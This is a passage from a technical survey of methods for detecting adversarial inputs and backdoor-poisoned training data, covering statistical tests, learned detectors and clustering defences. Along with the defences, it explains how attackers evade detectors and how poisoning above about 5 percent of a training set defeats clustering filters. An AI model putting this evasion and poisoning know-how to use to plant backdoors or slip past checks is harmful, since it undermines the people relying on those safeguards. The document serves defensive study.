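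Harmless changes also affected the statistic. Mirroring the digits raised the MMD from 0.105 to 0.306, slightly more than a weak FGSM attack did (0.281).

Carlini and Wagner then repeated the test with their own stronger attack, making no attempt to evade detection. The test did not detect 100 adversarial MNIST images, or 10,000 adversarial images from CIFAR-10, the entire test set. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples.

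In principle, MMD can detect any difference between two sources, so the result suggested that adversarial and natural images have the same distribution. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the failure and attributes it to how researchers had used the test. A Gaussian kernel on pixels is a poor measure of similarity between images, and nobody had tuned its width σ. The shuffling also assumes that inputs are independent, but an attacker may make several adversarial images from one photograph.

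Gao and colleagues' version of the MMD test measures similarity mainly in the feature space of the classifier under attack. It tunes the kernel on part of the incoming batch to make the estimated MMD² large relative to its random variation, then tests the rest. Instead of shuffling, it uses the wild bootstrap, a resampling method that allows for dependence between inputs. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 500 images, this test had the highest detection rate against all six attacks. The features still had to be chosen carefully, because an MMD test using Mahalanobis distances or local intrinsic dimensionality flagged natural batches far more often than the 5 percent allowed.

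### Smaller and mixed batches

A monitor that needs hundreds of adversarial images may raise the alarm too late. Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD is inefficient because it mainly detects a shift in the features' average position, while adversarial images often differ in other ways. Their first alternative compares how widely the features spread in the two sets of images. The second adds random noise to each image several times and compares how the features vary in response between the sets. USAD combines the two tests and accounts for the correlation between them.

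The table shows the share of batches flagged with a 5 percent budget. The model is a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the batches contain only PGD images. In the last column, the attacker also tries to keep the statistic low.

| Statistic | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images | 10 images, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on the classifier's features (Gao and colleagues) | 29% | 49% | 83% | not reported |
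| MMD with several kernels | 75% | 98% | 100% | not reported |
| Spread of features | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19% |
| Response to noise | 49% | 83% | 100% | 39% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

The spread of features is the best single statistic against an attacker who ignores the detector, but the worst against one who adapts to it. Adaptive attacks weaken USAD much less, and with 20 images it still flagged 99.8 percent of the adaptive batches.

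Real traffic mixes attacks with ordinary queries, which makes detection harder. When 40 of the 50 images in a batch were clean, the spread statistic flagged 78 percent of batches and USAD flagged 35 percent. Gao and colleagues' test flagged 5 percent, no better than its false-alarm rate. An attacker who sends one adversarial image among thousands of ordinary ones would be even harder to detect.

Flagging a batch also doesn't identify which inputs are adversarial. Grosse and colleagues saw this as the main limitation of their test. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank the images by their contribution to the result, but the false-alarm guarantee applies only to the batch as a whole. They recommend using the test as a monitor that triggers closer inspection, and warn that harmless changes in the data can set it off.

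### A p-value for a single input

The same reasoning about ranks gives a p-value for one input. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from any score the defender already has, such as a Mahalanobis distance or the output of a neural network. If higher scores are more unusual and there are n calibration examples, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

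p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 999 calibration scores and four of them are at least as high as the new one. Then p = (1 + 4)/(999 + 1) = 5/1000, or 0.005. A detector that allows a false-alarm rate of 1 percent flags the input, but one that allows only 0.1 percent does not. The smallest possible p-value with 999 calibration scores is 1/1000, so a defender who wants a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent needs more calibration scores.

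The p-value is valid if the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. A normal input is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top five is 5/1000. Ties can only lower that chance. The defender must also build the score without using the calibration data. The guarantee no longer holds if live traffic starts to differ from those data, although *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions for some such shifts.

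The guarantee is that a normal input has a p-value of t or less with probability at most t. This limits false alarms but does not ensure that attacks are detected. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy the guarantee. With a false-alarm limit of 1 percent, it would flag 1 percent of both normal inputs and attacks.

The guarantee on false alarms holds only on average over all the calibration sets a defender might have collected. Bates and colleagues point out that a company with only one such set may therefore have a false-positive rate above its budget. With 999 calibration scores and a budget of 1 percent, the actual rate lies between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent for 95 of every 100 calibration sets. They also construct more cautious p-values, whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90 percent, but a detector that uses them may miss more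 attacks.

The p-values of different inputs are not independent, because they are all computed from the same calibration data. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values into one test of a whole batch, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues prove that with three times as many new inputs as calibration examples, and large numbers of both, a Fisher test set to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent has an actual rate of about 20.5 percent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, remains valid on average despite this dependence.

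### The principal-component test

Because conformal p-values control false alarms for any score, detection depends on finding a score that separates attacks from normal inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built one from the principal components of the pixels. They expressed each image as a list of coefficients, one per component, and divided each coefficient by its standard deviation in the training data. Their score was the variance of the last coefficients (the 700th to the 784th on MNIST), which belong to the components along which normal images vary least.

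The AUROC against FGSM was 1.00 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a set of small photographs), and at least 0.92 against an attack that takes repeated small steps. On MNIST, every FGSM image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations above the average for normal images.

Carlini and Wagner traced this large number to how MNIST was made. Each digit is centered in its frame, so the pixels along the border are almost always zero. The last 74 components consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. Most attacks change the border pixels slightly, and dividing that change by a standard deviation close to zero gives a very large coefficient. For example, if the standard deviation were 0.000001, a change of 0.04 in a pixel would become a coefficient of 40,000.

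The test had therefore picked up a peculiarity of MNIST. When Carlini and Wagner ran their own attack on CIFAR-10, where border pixels vary like any others, they found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's good results on CIFAR-10 came from weaker attacks. Their attempts to make adversarial images with normal scores had mostly failed, but Carlini and Wagner succeeded by confining the changes to the leading components, which the test ignores. (Spectral methods for finding poisoned training data examine the leading components instead.)

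### Comparing the source and destination classes

*When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) bases its score on what an attack has to achieve. The attacker starts with an image from a source class, say a cat, and alters it until the network assigns it to a destination class, say a truck. If the alteration is small, the image's features should be unusual for a truck and still closely resemble those of a cat. The kernel-density detector of Feinman and colleagues checks only for the first sign.

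The defender first fits a null model, which is a probability density f(z | c) for the feature vectors z that a deep layer of the network produces from normal images in each class c. Miller and colleagues use mixtures of Gaussians. Many layers produce no negative numbers, so for those layers the researchers take logarithms first to avoid giving probability to values that can't occur.

For a new image, the network's answer is the destination class, d. The detector doesn't know the source class, so it takes the most likely of the others, ŝ, which is the class with the highest density f(z | c). It then forms two pairs of probabilities. P contains the null-model densities of d and ŝ, rescaled to add up to 1, and Q contains the network's own probabilities for the same two classes, rescaled in the same way. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far P departs from Q:

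D(P‖Q) = P_d ln(P_d/Q_d) + P_ŝ ln(P_ŝ/Q_ŝ)

Suppose the network gives "truck" 0.95 and "cat" 0.05, while the null model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The score is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.95) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.05), or about 1.50. For an ordinary truck, the network might give 0.99 and 0.01 and the null model 0.97 and 0.03, so the score is about 0.01. Because the rescaling keeps only the ratio of the two densities, an image that is very improbable under both classes can still get a low score if that ratio agrees with the network's probabilities.

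Miller and colleagues also measure the divergence at several layers and keep the largest value. They give more weight to mistakes the network rarely makes on normal images. Confusing a cat with a dog is common, so it is weaker evidence of an attack than confusing a cat with a truck. Their preferred version models a layer's features in pairs (79,800 pairs for a layer with 400 features), in case an attack disturbs only a few features.

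On clean MNIST images, the basic detector reached an AUROC of 0.992 against FGSM, compared with 0.975 for the kernel-density detector. The gap widened when the normal test images contained random noise but the training images did not, so the detector had to distinguish harmless noise from an attack. The kernel-density detector's AUROC fell to 0.783, while a version of the new score that used the same kind of density estimate reached 0.920.

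## Neural networks trained to recognise abnormal inputs

A designer can train a neural network to compute the anomaly score instead of choosing a formula for it. The network may be a classifier that learns from examples of attacks, an autoencoder that learns to reproduce normal inputs, or a density model that learns how probable those inputs are. The choice affects whether the detector learns what normal inputs look like or only what certain attacks look like.

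### A second classifier

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to an image classifier. They trained the classifier on CIFAR-10 as usual, then attacked every training image to obtain equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. They froze the classifier's weights and trained the detector to compute p, the probability that an image is adversarial, from the output of one of the classifier's inner layers. Training minimises a loss of −ln(1 − p) for each clean image and −ln p for each adversarial one. For an adversarial image, the loss is 0.11 if p = 0.9 and 2.30 if p = 0.1. The trained detector flags an image when p exceeds the threshold.

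This procedure doesn't require the detector to learn what normal images have in common. The detector can reduce its training loss by relying on any trace that the training attack leaves, even if other attacks don't leave it. Metzen and colleagues still reported that their detectors also recognised attacks similar to or weaker than the training attack.

When Carlini and Wagner re-tested the design in 2017, it detected 99 percent of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. They then used their own stronger attack, without trying to evade the detector. The best detector they could train caught 81 percent of those images, but it also wrongly flagged 28 percent of ordinary images.

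Failure to generalise may not fully explain the drop, because a strong attack can be hard to detect even after training on it. Carlini and Wagner saw this with two other kinds of second classifier, which they trained on examples of the stronger attack. One kind examines the image itself, and the other examines principal components of the classifier's inner layers. The table shows their results against the stronger attack, again with an oblivious attacker.

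| What the second classifier examines | Data | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner layer (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 28% |
| Image | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 40% |
| Principal components of the first layer examined | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 40% |
| Principal components of the first layer examined | MNIST | 62% | 37% |

The classifiers that examine the image did much better on MNIST, catching about 98 percent of attacks, but an informed attacker could evade them there too.

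### Attacks left out of training

A clearer test of generalisation is to train the detector on one attack and test it on another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a detector trained on FGSM images that could not detect JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels. A detector trained on alterations of one size also failed on other sizes, especially smaller ones, which conflicts with Metzen and colleagues' finding about weaker attacks.

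Newer detectors generalise better, particularly to attacks that resemble the training attack. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector that uses features from a network already trained on other images. After training on FGSM alone, the detector averaged 99.8 percent accuracy on other gradient-based attacks, including BIM and PGD, which repeat FGSM's basic step. Its macro-F1 was 84.4 percent on TIPIM, which alters images in a different way. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of attacks flagged, and macro-F1 averages it over the attacked and clean classes. Training on an attack more closely related to TIPIM raised the macro-F1 to 98.1 percent.

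The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* was trained on two attacks and flagged 98 to 100 percent of images from four others. Its accuracy figures imply false-positive rates of about 5 to 11 percent, which would be high for a service with mostly honest users. One older detector in the paper's comparison caught only 51 percent of images from Carlini and Wagner's attack. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports that even well-trained detectors have trouble detecting adversarial images made by generative models.

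Training a detector on many attacks at once doesn't show that it can catch new ones. *NeuroTrace* (2026) points out that a detector trained on every attack in the test set has not been tested on an unseen one.

A study of attacks on computer networks shows how large the difference can be. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones. As a check, Zaro also removed one of six attack families from the training data at a time and tested the detectors on it. With thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 1 percent, four classifiers caught nearly all known attacks and at least 90.9 percent of realistically altered ones. Their average detection rates for the missing families were much lower:

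| Classifier | Unseen families detected |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 22.8% |

The random forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees. An altered attack stays close to the original, but a new family of attacks may be far from it. Although these classifiers examined network traffic rather than inputs to a learned model, testing a detector of abnormal model inputs on altered attacks could also give a misleading picture of how well it catches new families.

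### Autoencoders

An autoencoder avoids the need for attack examples. It consists of an encoder e, which compresses an input into fewer numbers, and a decoder g, which tries to restore the input from them. The designer trains both on normal inputs only, to minimise the reconstruction error

s(x) = ‖x − g(e(x))‖²

An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The compressed version cannot hold everything, so the network has to use regularities in the normal data. An input without those regularities should be reconstructed poorly, and the reconstruction error therefore serves as the anomaly score. Zaro's autoencoder, for example, reduces 82 measurements of a network connection to 64 numbers and then to 16 before expanding them again. Its threshold was the 99th percentile of the errors on separate normal traffic.

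The reconstruction error is less informative about adversarial examples, because the attacker's changes are small. If clean images have errors between 4 and 10 and an attack adds 1, an image that started at 5 now scores 6, still within the normal range. Some detectors therefore give the classifier both the original image and the reconstruction, and flag the image if the two answers differ. Others apply the autoencoder to something derived from the image, such as a map of how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's answer. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues tested a detector of this kind in *Unity is strength* (2023). Its highest F1 score was about 73 percent, against FGSM, and its scores against other attacks were much lower.

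An autoencoder can also reconstruct kinds of input that were not in its training data. One trained on detailed photographs may reconstruct a plain grey square almost perfectly, because a few numbers are enough to describe the square. A low error therefore means that the input was easy to compress and restore, but it may still be abnormal.

### Density models

A density model estimates how concentrated the normal data are around each possible input, and the detector flags inputs where the density is low. One common type is the normalising flow, a network f that transforms an input x reversibly into a vector z of the same length. Training arranges for normal inputs to become vectors that follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The log-likelihood of an input is then

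log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term measures how probable the transformed vector is. The second accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. Training maximises the average of log p(x) over normal inputs, and the detector uses −log p(x) as its score.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from SVHN than to new CIFAR-10 images. This happened even though the design in principle learns normality directly. The average negative log-likelihood was 3.46 bits per dimension for the new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 for the house numbers, where a lower figure means a more likely image. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A flow trained on pictures of clothing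 likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing.

The same thing happened with two other kinds of density model, and averaging five flows did not help. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihoods.

### Explanations for the likelihood paradox

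Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to simple statistics. House-number images (SVHN) have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. For example, data drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 have an average log-density of −1.42 under that distribution, while data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 have an average of −1.04. The narrower data have a higher likelihood because they stay near the peak. The researchers confirmed that reducing the contrast of images raised their likelihood.

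Another explanation concerns the typical set, the region where nearly all samples from a distribution fall. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units away from it. A detector based on this idea, called a typicality test, flags inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) instead gives image complexity as the cause, and argues that it also explains why typicality tests fail.

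*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why the flow never generates house numbers, although it rates them as likely. The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, so a density of 1,000 over a volume of 0.000001 gives a probability of only 0.001. Simple images vary in fewer directions, so they can occupy a region of high density and almost no volume. The method therefore accepts an input only if its likelihood is high and the model's density also extends in many directions around it. The table compares the AUROC of this method with others.

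| Score | CIFAR-10 model, house numbers | CIFAR-10 model, faces | House-number model, CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Likelihood corrected for image complexity | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Likelihood and local dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.919 | 0.887 | 0.948 |

A normalised autoencoder turns reconstruction error into a density and learns to reconstruct abnormal inputs badly. Correcting likelihood for complexity improves detection of house-number images but makes detection worse when plain likelihood already works. All these tests used unfamiliar images, so they don't show how well the scores detect adversarial examples.

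### Why a perfect density model is not enough

The explanations above leave open the possibility that a better model would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it would not, because density depends on how we choose to describe the data. If a reversible function f changes the description from x to f(x), the new density is

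p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Suppose a factory makes square tiles, and the density of their side lengths is 0.2 at 1 cm and 0.4 at 3 cm. The 1 cm tile appears more anomalous because its density is lower. If we describe the same tiles by area, we divide each density by twice the side length. This gives 0.1 for the small tile and 0.067 for the large one, so the large tile now appears more anomalous, even though both sets of densities are correct.

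Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. It can make the density equal everywhere, so that no input stands out. With two or more dimensions, it can also swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Requiring the transformed data to follow a standard Gaussian therefore does not fix the problem.

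Kamkari and colleagues object that such arguments assume normal and abnormal data overlap, whereas probably no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give SVHN's house numbers a density of zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh had already argued that adding even slight random noise makes every image possible under both sources. In practice, density models spread some probability over all inputs, so the choice of coordinates still matters.

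The results in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) fit this view. The researchers tested flow likelihood on 47 tabular data sets, such as medical measurements. Its average AUROC of 0.858 was the highest of 14 methods, and its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one data set. Flow likelihood also beat six other trained detectors on nine of ten sets of image and text features taken from pre-trained networks. The researchers attribute the difference from raw images to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations. However, nobody had designed the anomalies in these tests to look normal.

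### Training with auxiliary outliers

A designer can give the detector some idea of what anomalies look like by adding a collection of unrelated inputs to the training. The training objective then has two parts:

average cost on normal inputs + λ × average cost on outliers

For a density model, the second loss term is high when an outlier's likelihood is close to that of normal inputs. The number λ sets the weight of this term. Nalisnick and colleagues note that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used this method to reduce the confusion between CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

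Training a detector with auxiliary outliers is related to a remedy that Le Lan and Dinh discuss, dividing the density of normal data by the density of a chosen background. A change of coordinates affects both densities equally, so their ratio stays the same, but the designer has to guess which background to use. A detector trained with auxiliary outliers likewise learns how normal data differ from those outliers. If the outliers are photographs of other subjects, the detector may not learn to detect a small adversarial change to a photograph of a familiar subject.

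### Isolation forests

An isolation forest needs neither attacks nor outliers, and it does not estimate a density. It builds many trees from random samples of the reference data. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature at random and cuts the data at a random value, until every point is alone. Unusual points tend to need fewer cuts. With the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the first cut isolates 20 with a probability of 16/19, or 84 percent, while the value 2 always needs at least two cuts. The score is

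s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

where h(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x, and c(n) is the average expected for a sample of n points. An average input scores about 0.5, and an easily isolated one scores closer to 1.

A defender can protect a classifier by building an isolation forest from the classifier's feature vectors instead of raw pixels. Isolation forests are fast and make no assumption about the shape of the data. However, each cut uses only one feature, so an input with ordinary values in an unusual combination may take many cuts to isolate. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, isolation forests had an average AUROC of 0.801.

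A detector trained only on normal data can still miss new attacks. Zaro trained an isolation forest and the autoencoder described above on normal traffic alone, so every attack family was new to them. Neither closed the gap between known and unseen attacks.

### Combining several scores

Different detectors often catch different attacks, which is a reason to combine them. Craighero and colleagues' ENAD detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, local intrinsic dimensionality and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the normal data. Each method scores an image at four layers of the classifier, giving 12 scores. Logistic regression, which computes a probability from a weighted sum, then combines them:

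P(adversarial) = 1 / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁s₁ + … + β₁₂s₁₂))

As in Lee and colleagues' detector, the weights β come from labelled examples that include attacked images. The best weights depend on the attack. In one of the two networks tested, the middle layers were most useful against FGSM and the last layer against BIM.

Craighero and colleagues found that ENAD had the best results in 21 of 24 settings when they trained and tested it on the same attack. It did worse when they trained it on FGSM and tested it on other attacks. They also tried a harder attack that makes the classifier very confident in its wrong answer. In the setting they examined most closely, ENAD and its three component detectors all failed against this harder attack after training on FGSM, but did better after training on DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack.

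Other tests compared ENAD with JTLA, a detector that combines scores from several layers without using any attack examples. ENAD outperformed JTLA in every comparison when trained on the attack being tested, and in 7 of 12 when trained only on FGSM.

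## Finding poisoned training data and updates by clustering

The detectors described so far compare a new input with examples the defender trusts. A defender searching a training set for poison often has no such examples. The data may come from paid crowd workers, online reviews or customers' behaviour, and checking a large part of them by hand would be expensive. The defender then has to infer what is normal from the suspect data themselves, assuming that most of them are clean.

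The search also has to be done separately within each class. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". These pictures are inconspicuous in the full training set, because it contains thousands of other trucks and the differences between classes are far larger than the difference the trigger makes. But among the images labelled "deer", they form a small group that shares something the other images lack.

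To find this group, the defender usually trains a network on the suspect data and examines its feature space. The network learns the backdoor too. To label a truck "deer", it has to respond strongly to the trigger, and that response sets the poisoned images apart. The defender then removes these images and retrains the network. This all happens before anyone uses the model, whereas some other methods look for unusual processing when a trigger appears.

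### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed the first such search that needed no trusted data. They reasoned that a poisoned network gives a real deer and a triggered truck the same answer for different reasons. It responds to the features of a deer in one case, and to the features of a truck together with the trigger in the other. The activations, which are the numbers a layer produces, should therefore differ. The method has five steps:

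1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Separate the activations by label and compress each group to ten dimensions, because distances distinguish near from far poorly when there are very many dimensions.
4. Divide each group into two clusters.
5. Decide which cluster, if either, is poisoned.

For the fourth step Chen and colleagues use two-means clustering, which looks for the division into clusters A and B that minimises

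Σ_{i in A} ‖z_i − a‖² + Σ_{i in B} ‖z_i − b‖²

Here z_i is the compressed activation vector of example i, and a and b are the means of the two clusters. The algorithm starts with two provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It divides the values 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11 into {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11}, but it also divides 1, 2, 3 and 4 into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, although those values are evenly spaced. The fifth step is necessary because two-means always returns two clusters, even for a class without any poison.

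Chen and colleagues tested three ways to make that decision. The most reliable was to train a new network without the suspect cluster, then use it to classify the examples in that cluster. If 500 images labelled "deer" are poisoned, the new network might classify 460 as trucks and 10 as deer. The score is the number of examples that keep their label divided by the number assigned to the most common other class, here 10/460, or about 0.02. A score below 1 indicates poison. The drawback is that this method requires training another network.

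Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes less computation. In most tests where 15 percent of a class was poisoned, one cluster held about 15 percent of the examples. Clean classes usually split more evenly, although two split 70 to 30. The defender can therefore call a cluster poisoned if its share of the class is smaller than the largest share an attacker could plausibly have planted. The remaining option is the silhouette score, which measures how clearly two clusters are separated. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.13, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

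In the original experiments on MNIST, with a tenth of the data poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97 percent accuracy, compared with 58.6 percent for clustering the raw pixels. Chen and colleagues also poisoned a set of film reviews by adding a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelling them negative. The method separated these without error. A person could confirm the poisoning from the most frequent words in the smaller cluster, which included the signature as well as "good" and "fun", words that are unexpected in negative reviews.

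### Spectral signatures

Two-means searches for a split into two compact groups. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) instead find the direction in feature space along which the examples of a class vary most, and expect the poisoned examples to lie far out along it.

For a class with n examples and feature vectors h₁ to h_n, the method first subtracts the class mean h̄ from each vector. It stacks the centred vectors into a matrix and finds the matrix's top singular vector, v, which is the direction of greatest variance. The score of example i is its squared projection on that direction:

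τ_i = (v · (h_i − h̄))²

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new network from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects, so this also removes some clean examples.

The method works if the poison itself creates the direction of greatest variance. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, let Δ be the difference between the mean vectors of the clean and poisoned examples, and let Σ_clean and Σ_poison be the covariance matrices of the two groups. The covariance of the whole class is

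Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two means. Tran and colleagues prove that if neither group has variance above σ² in any direction, and ε is below one half, the score separates the groups whenever

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Some threshold then has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it. With σ = 1 and 5 percent poison, the means must be about 11 units apart. With 1 percent poison, they must be about 24.5 units apart, because a smaller group adds less variance. The constant 6 is not the best possible, and the method may work at shorter distances than the proof requires.

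Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. Adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class usually made the network misclassify about 90 percent or more of triggered test images. In most reported cases, the filter left ten or fewer poisoned images, and after retraining the misclassification rate was within about 1 percentage point of a clean network's. The same search on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images.

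### SPECTRE and robust covariance

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily that search could fail. Clean images of deer vary much more in some directions than in others. If the poisoned images differ from the clean ones along a direction in which clean images hardly vary, the extra variance may be too small to make that direction the top one.

Suppose the clean images have variance 9 along one feature and 0.25 along another, and that 5 percent of the class is poison, shifted by 4 units along the second feature. The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 0.76 to the variance along the second feature, bringing it to 1.01. That is still less than 9, so the top singular vector still points along the first feature, where poisoned and clean images look alike.

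Whitening fixes this. It is the rescaling built into the Mahalanobis distance, and it gives clean data a variance of 1 in every direction. After whitening with the clean covariance, the first feature in the example has variance 1 and the second has 1.01/0.25, or about 4, so the poison is now in the direction of highest variance. But the defender doesn't know the clean covariance. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the mixed data would give both features a variance of 1, so neither would stand out.

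Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, which is designed to recover the mean and covariance of the majority of the data even when a small share is corrupt. When the vectors are long, the estimator needs far more examples than a class contains (here, each vector has 4,096 numbers and the class has 5,000 images), so SPECTRE first compresses the vectors. It tries different numbers of dimensions and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score, because successfully removing poison should make any remaining traces stand out.

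The outlier score is a compromise between two simpler ones. The squared length of a whitened vector counts all directions equally, which works when the poison is spread over several of them. The squared projection on the top direction works when the poison is concentrated there. SPECTRE uses

τ_i = h̃_iᵀ Q h̃_i / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

where h̃_i is the whitened vector, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened vectors, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. With α = 0 the score is proportional to the squared length, and as α grows it approaches the squared projection. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4.

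The table shows how often the model, retrained after each filter, still gave triggered CIFAR-10 images the attacker's label. The triggers were a single coloured pixel, three different pixels spread over different images, or a faint periodic pattern.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | Two-means | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
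| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |

In the second row, the attack was stronger with two of the filters than with no filter. The spectral filter removed clean images and left the poison, which increased the poison's share of the class. The two-means column only approximately tests Chen and colleagues' method, because the version used here removed a fixed number of images at random from the suspect cluster.

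Robust estimation accounts for much of the improvement. Against the one-pixel trigger with 125 poisoned images, filtering by SPECTRE's score removed none of them without whitening, 51 after whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 124 after whitening with the robust covariance. SPECTRE also found every poisoned image in attacks that used correctly labeled pictures of deer, which a person checking for wrong labels would have missed. The user must still estimate how many images are poisoned, and the tests added at most 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000.

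### When the poison is no longer a minority

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested the two methods from 2018 with larger amounts of poison. The study used CIFAR-10 and a set of small chest X-rays labelled as healthy or showing pneumonia. Tamang put a small white square in the corner of some training images and relabelled them as one fixed class, then trained a compact network five times at each of four poisoning rates (0, 1, 5 and 10 percent of the whole training set).

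The spectral score of each image became a percentile rank within its class. Two-means divided each class in two, and the detector flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35 percent of the class. This limit is there because two-means splits clean classes too. A combined score gave half its weight to the rank and half to the flag. These are the averages for CIFAR-10:

| Training set poisoned | Triggered images given the attacker's label | Spectral AUROC | Poison flagged by clustering | Combined AUROC |
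|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

At 10 percent the backdoor worked almost every time, yet clustering flagged nothing and the spectral score was close to chance.

Clustering fails because of the size of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so each class starts with 5,000. Poisoning 5 percent of the training set moves 2,500 images into the target class. The class then has 7,500 images, 33 percent of them poison, which is just under the limit. Poisoning 10 percent moves 5,000 images and makes the target class 50 percent poison. Even if two-means separates the poison perfectly, each cluster then holds half the class, so neither is a minority.

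In general, if the target class originally makes up a share q of the training set and the attacker poisons a share p, the poisoned part of the target class is

p/(q + p)

For CIFAR-10, where q = 0.1, the poisoned share of the target class passes 35 percent once p exceeds about 5.4 percent. With a hundred equal classes, the threshold for p would be about 0.54 percent. The target class in the X-ray data was larger, starting with about 26 percent of the data. After 10 percent poisoning, only 28 percent of the class was poisoned, and clustering caught 99.5 percent of the poisoned images.

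Tamang says this explanation fits the results but is unconfirmed. No class was flagged, so the smaller cluster exceeded 35 percent in every class. Tamang did not check whether the clusters in the target class matched the poisoned and clean images, and we can't infer this from the lack of flags.

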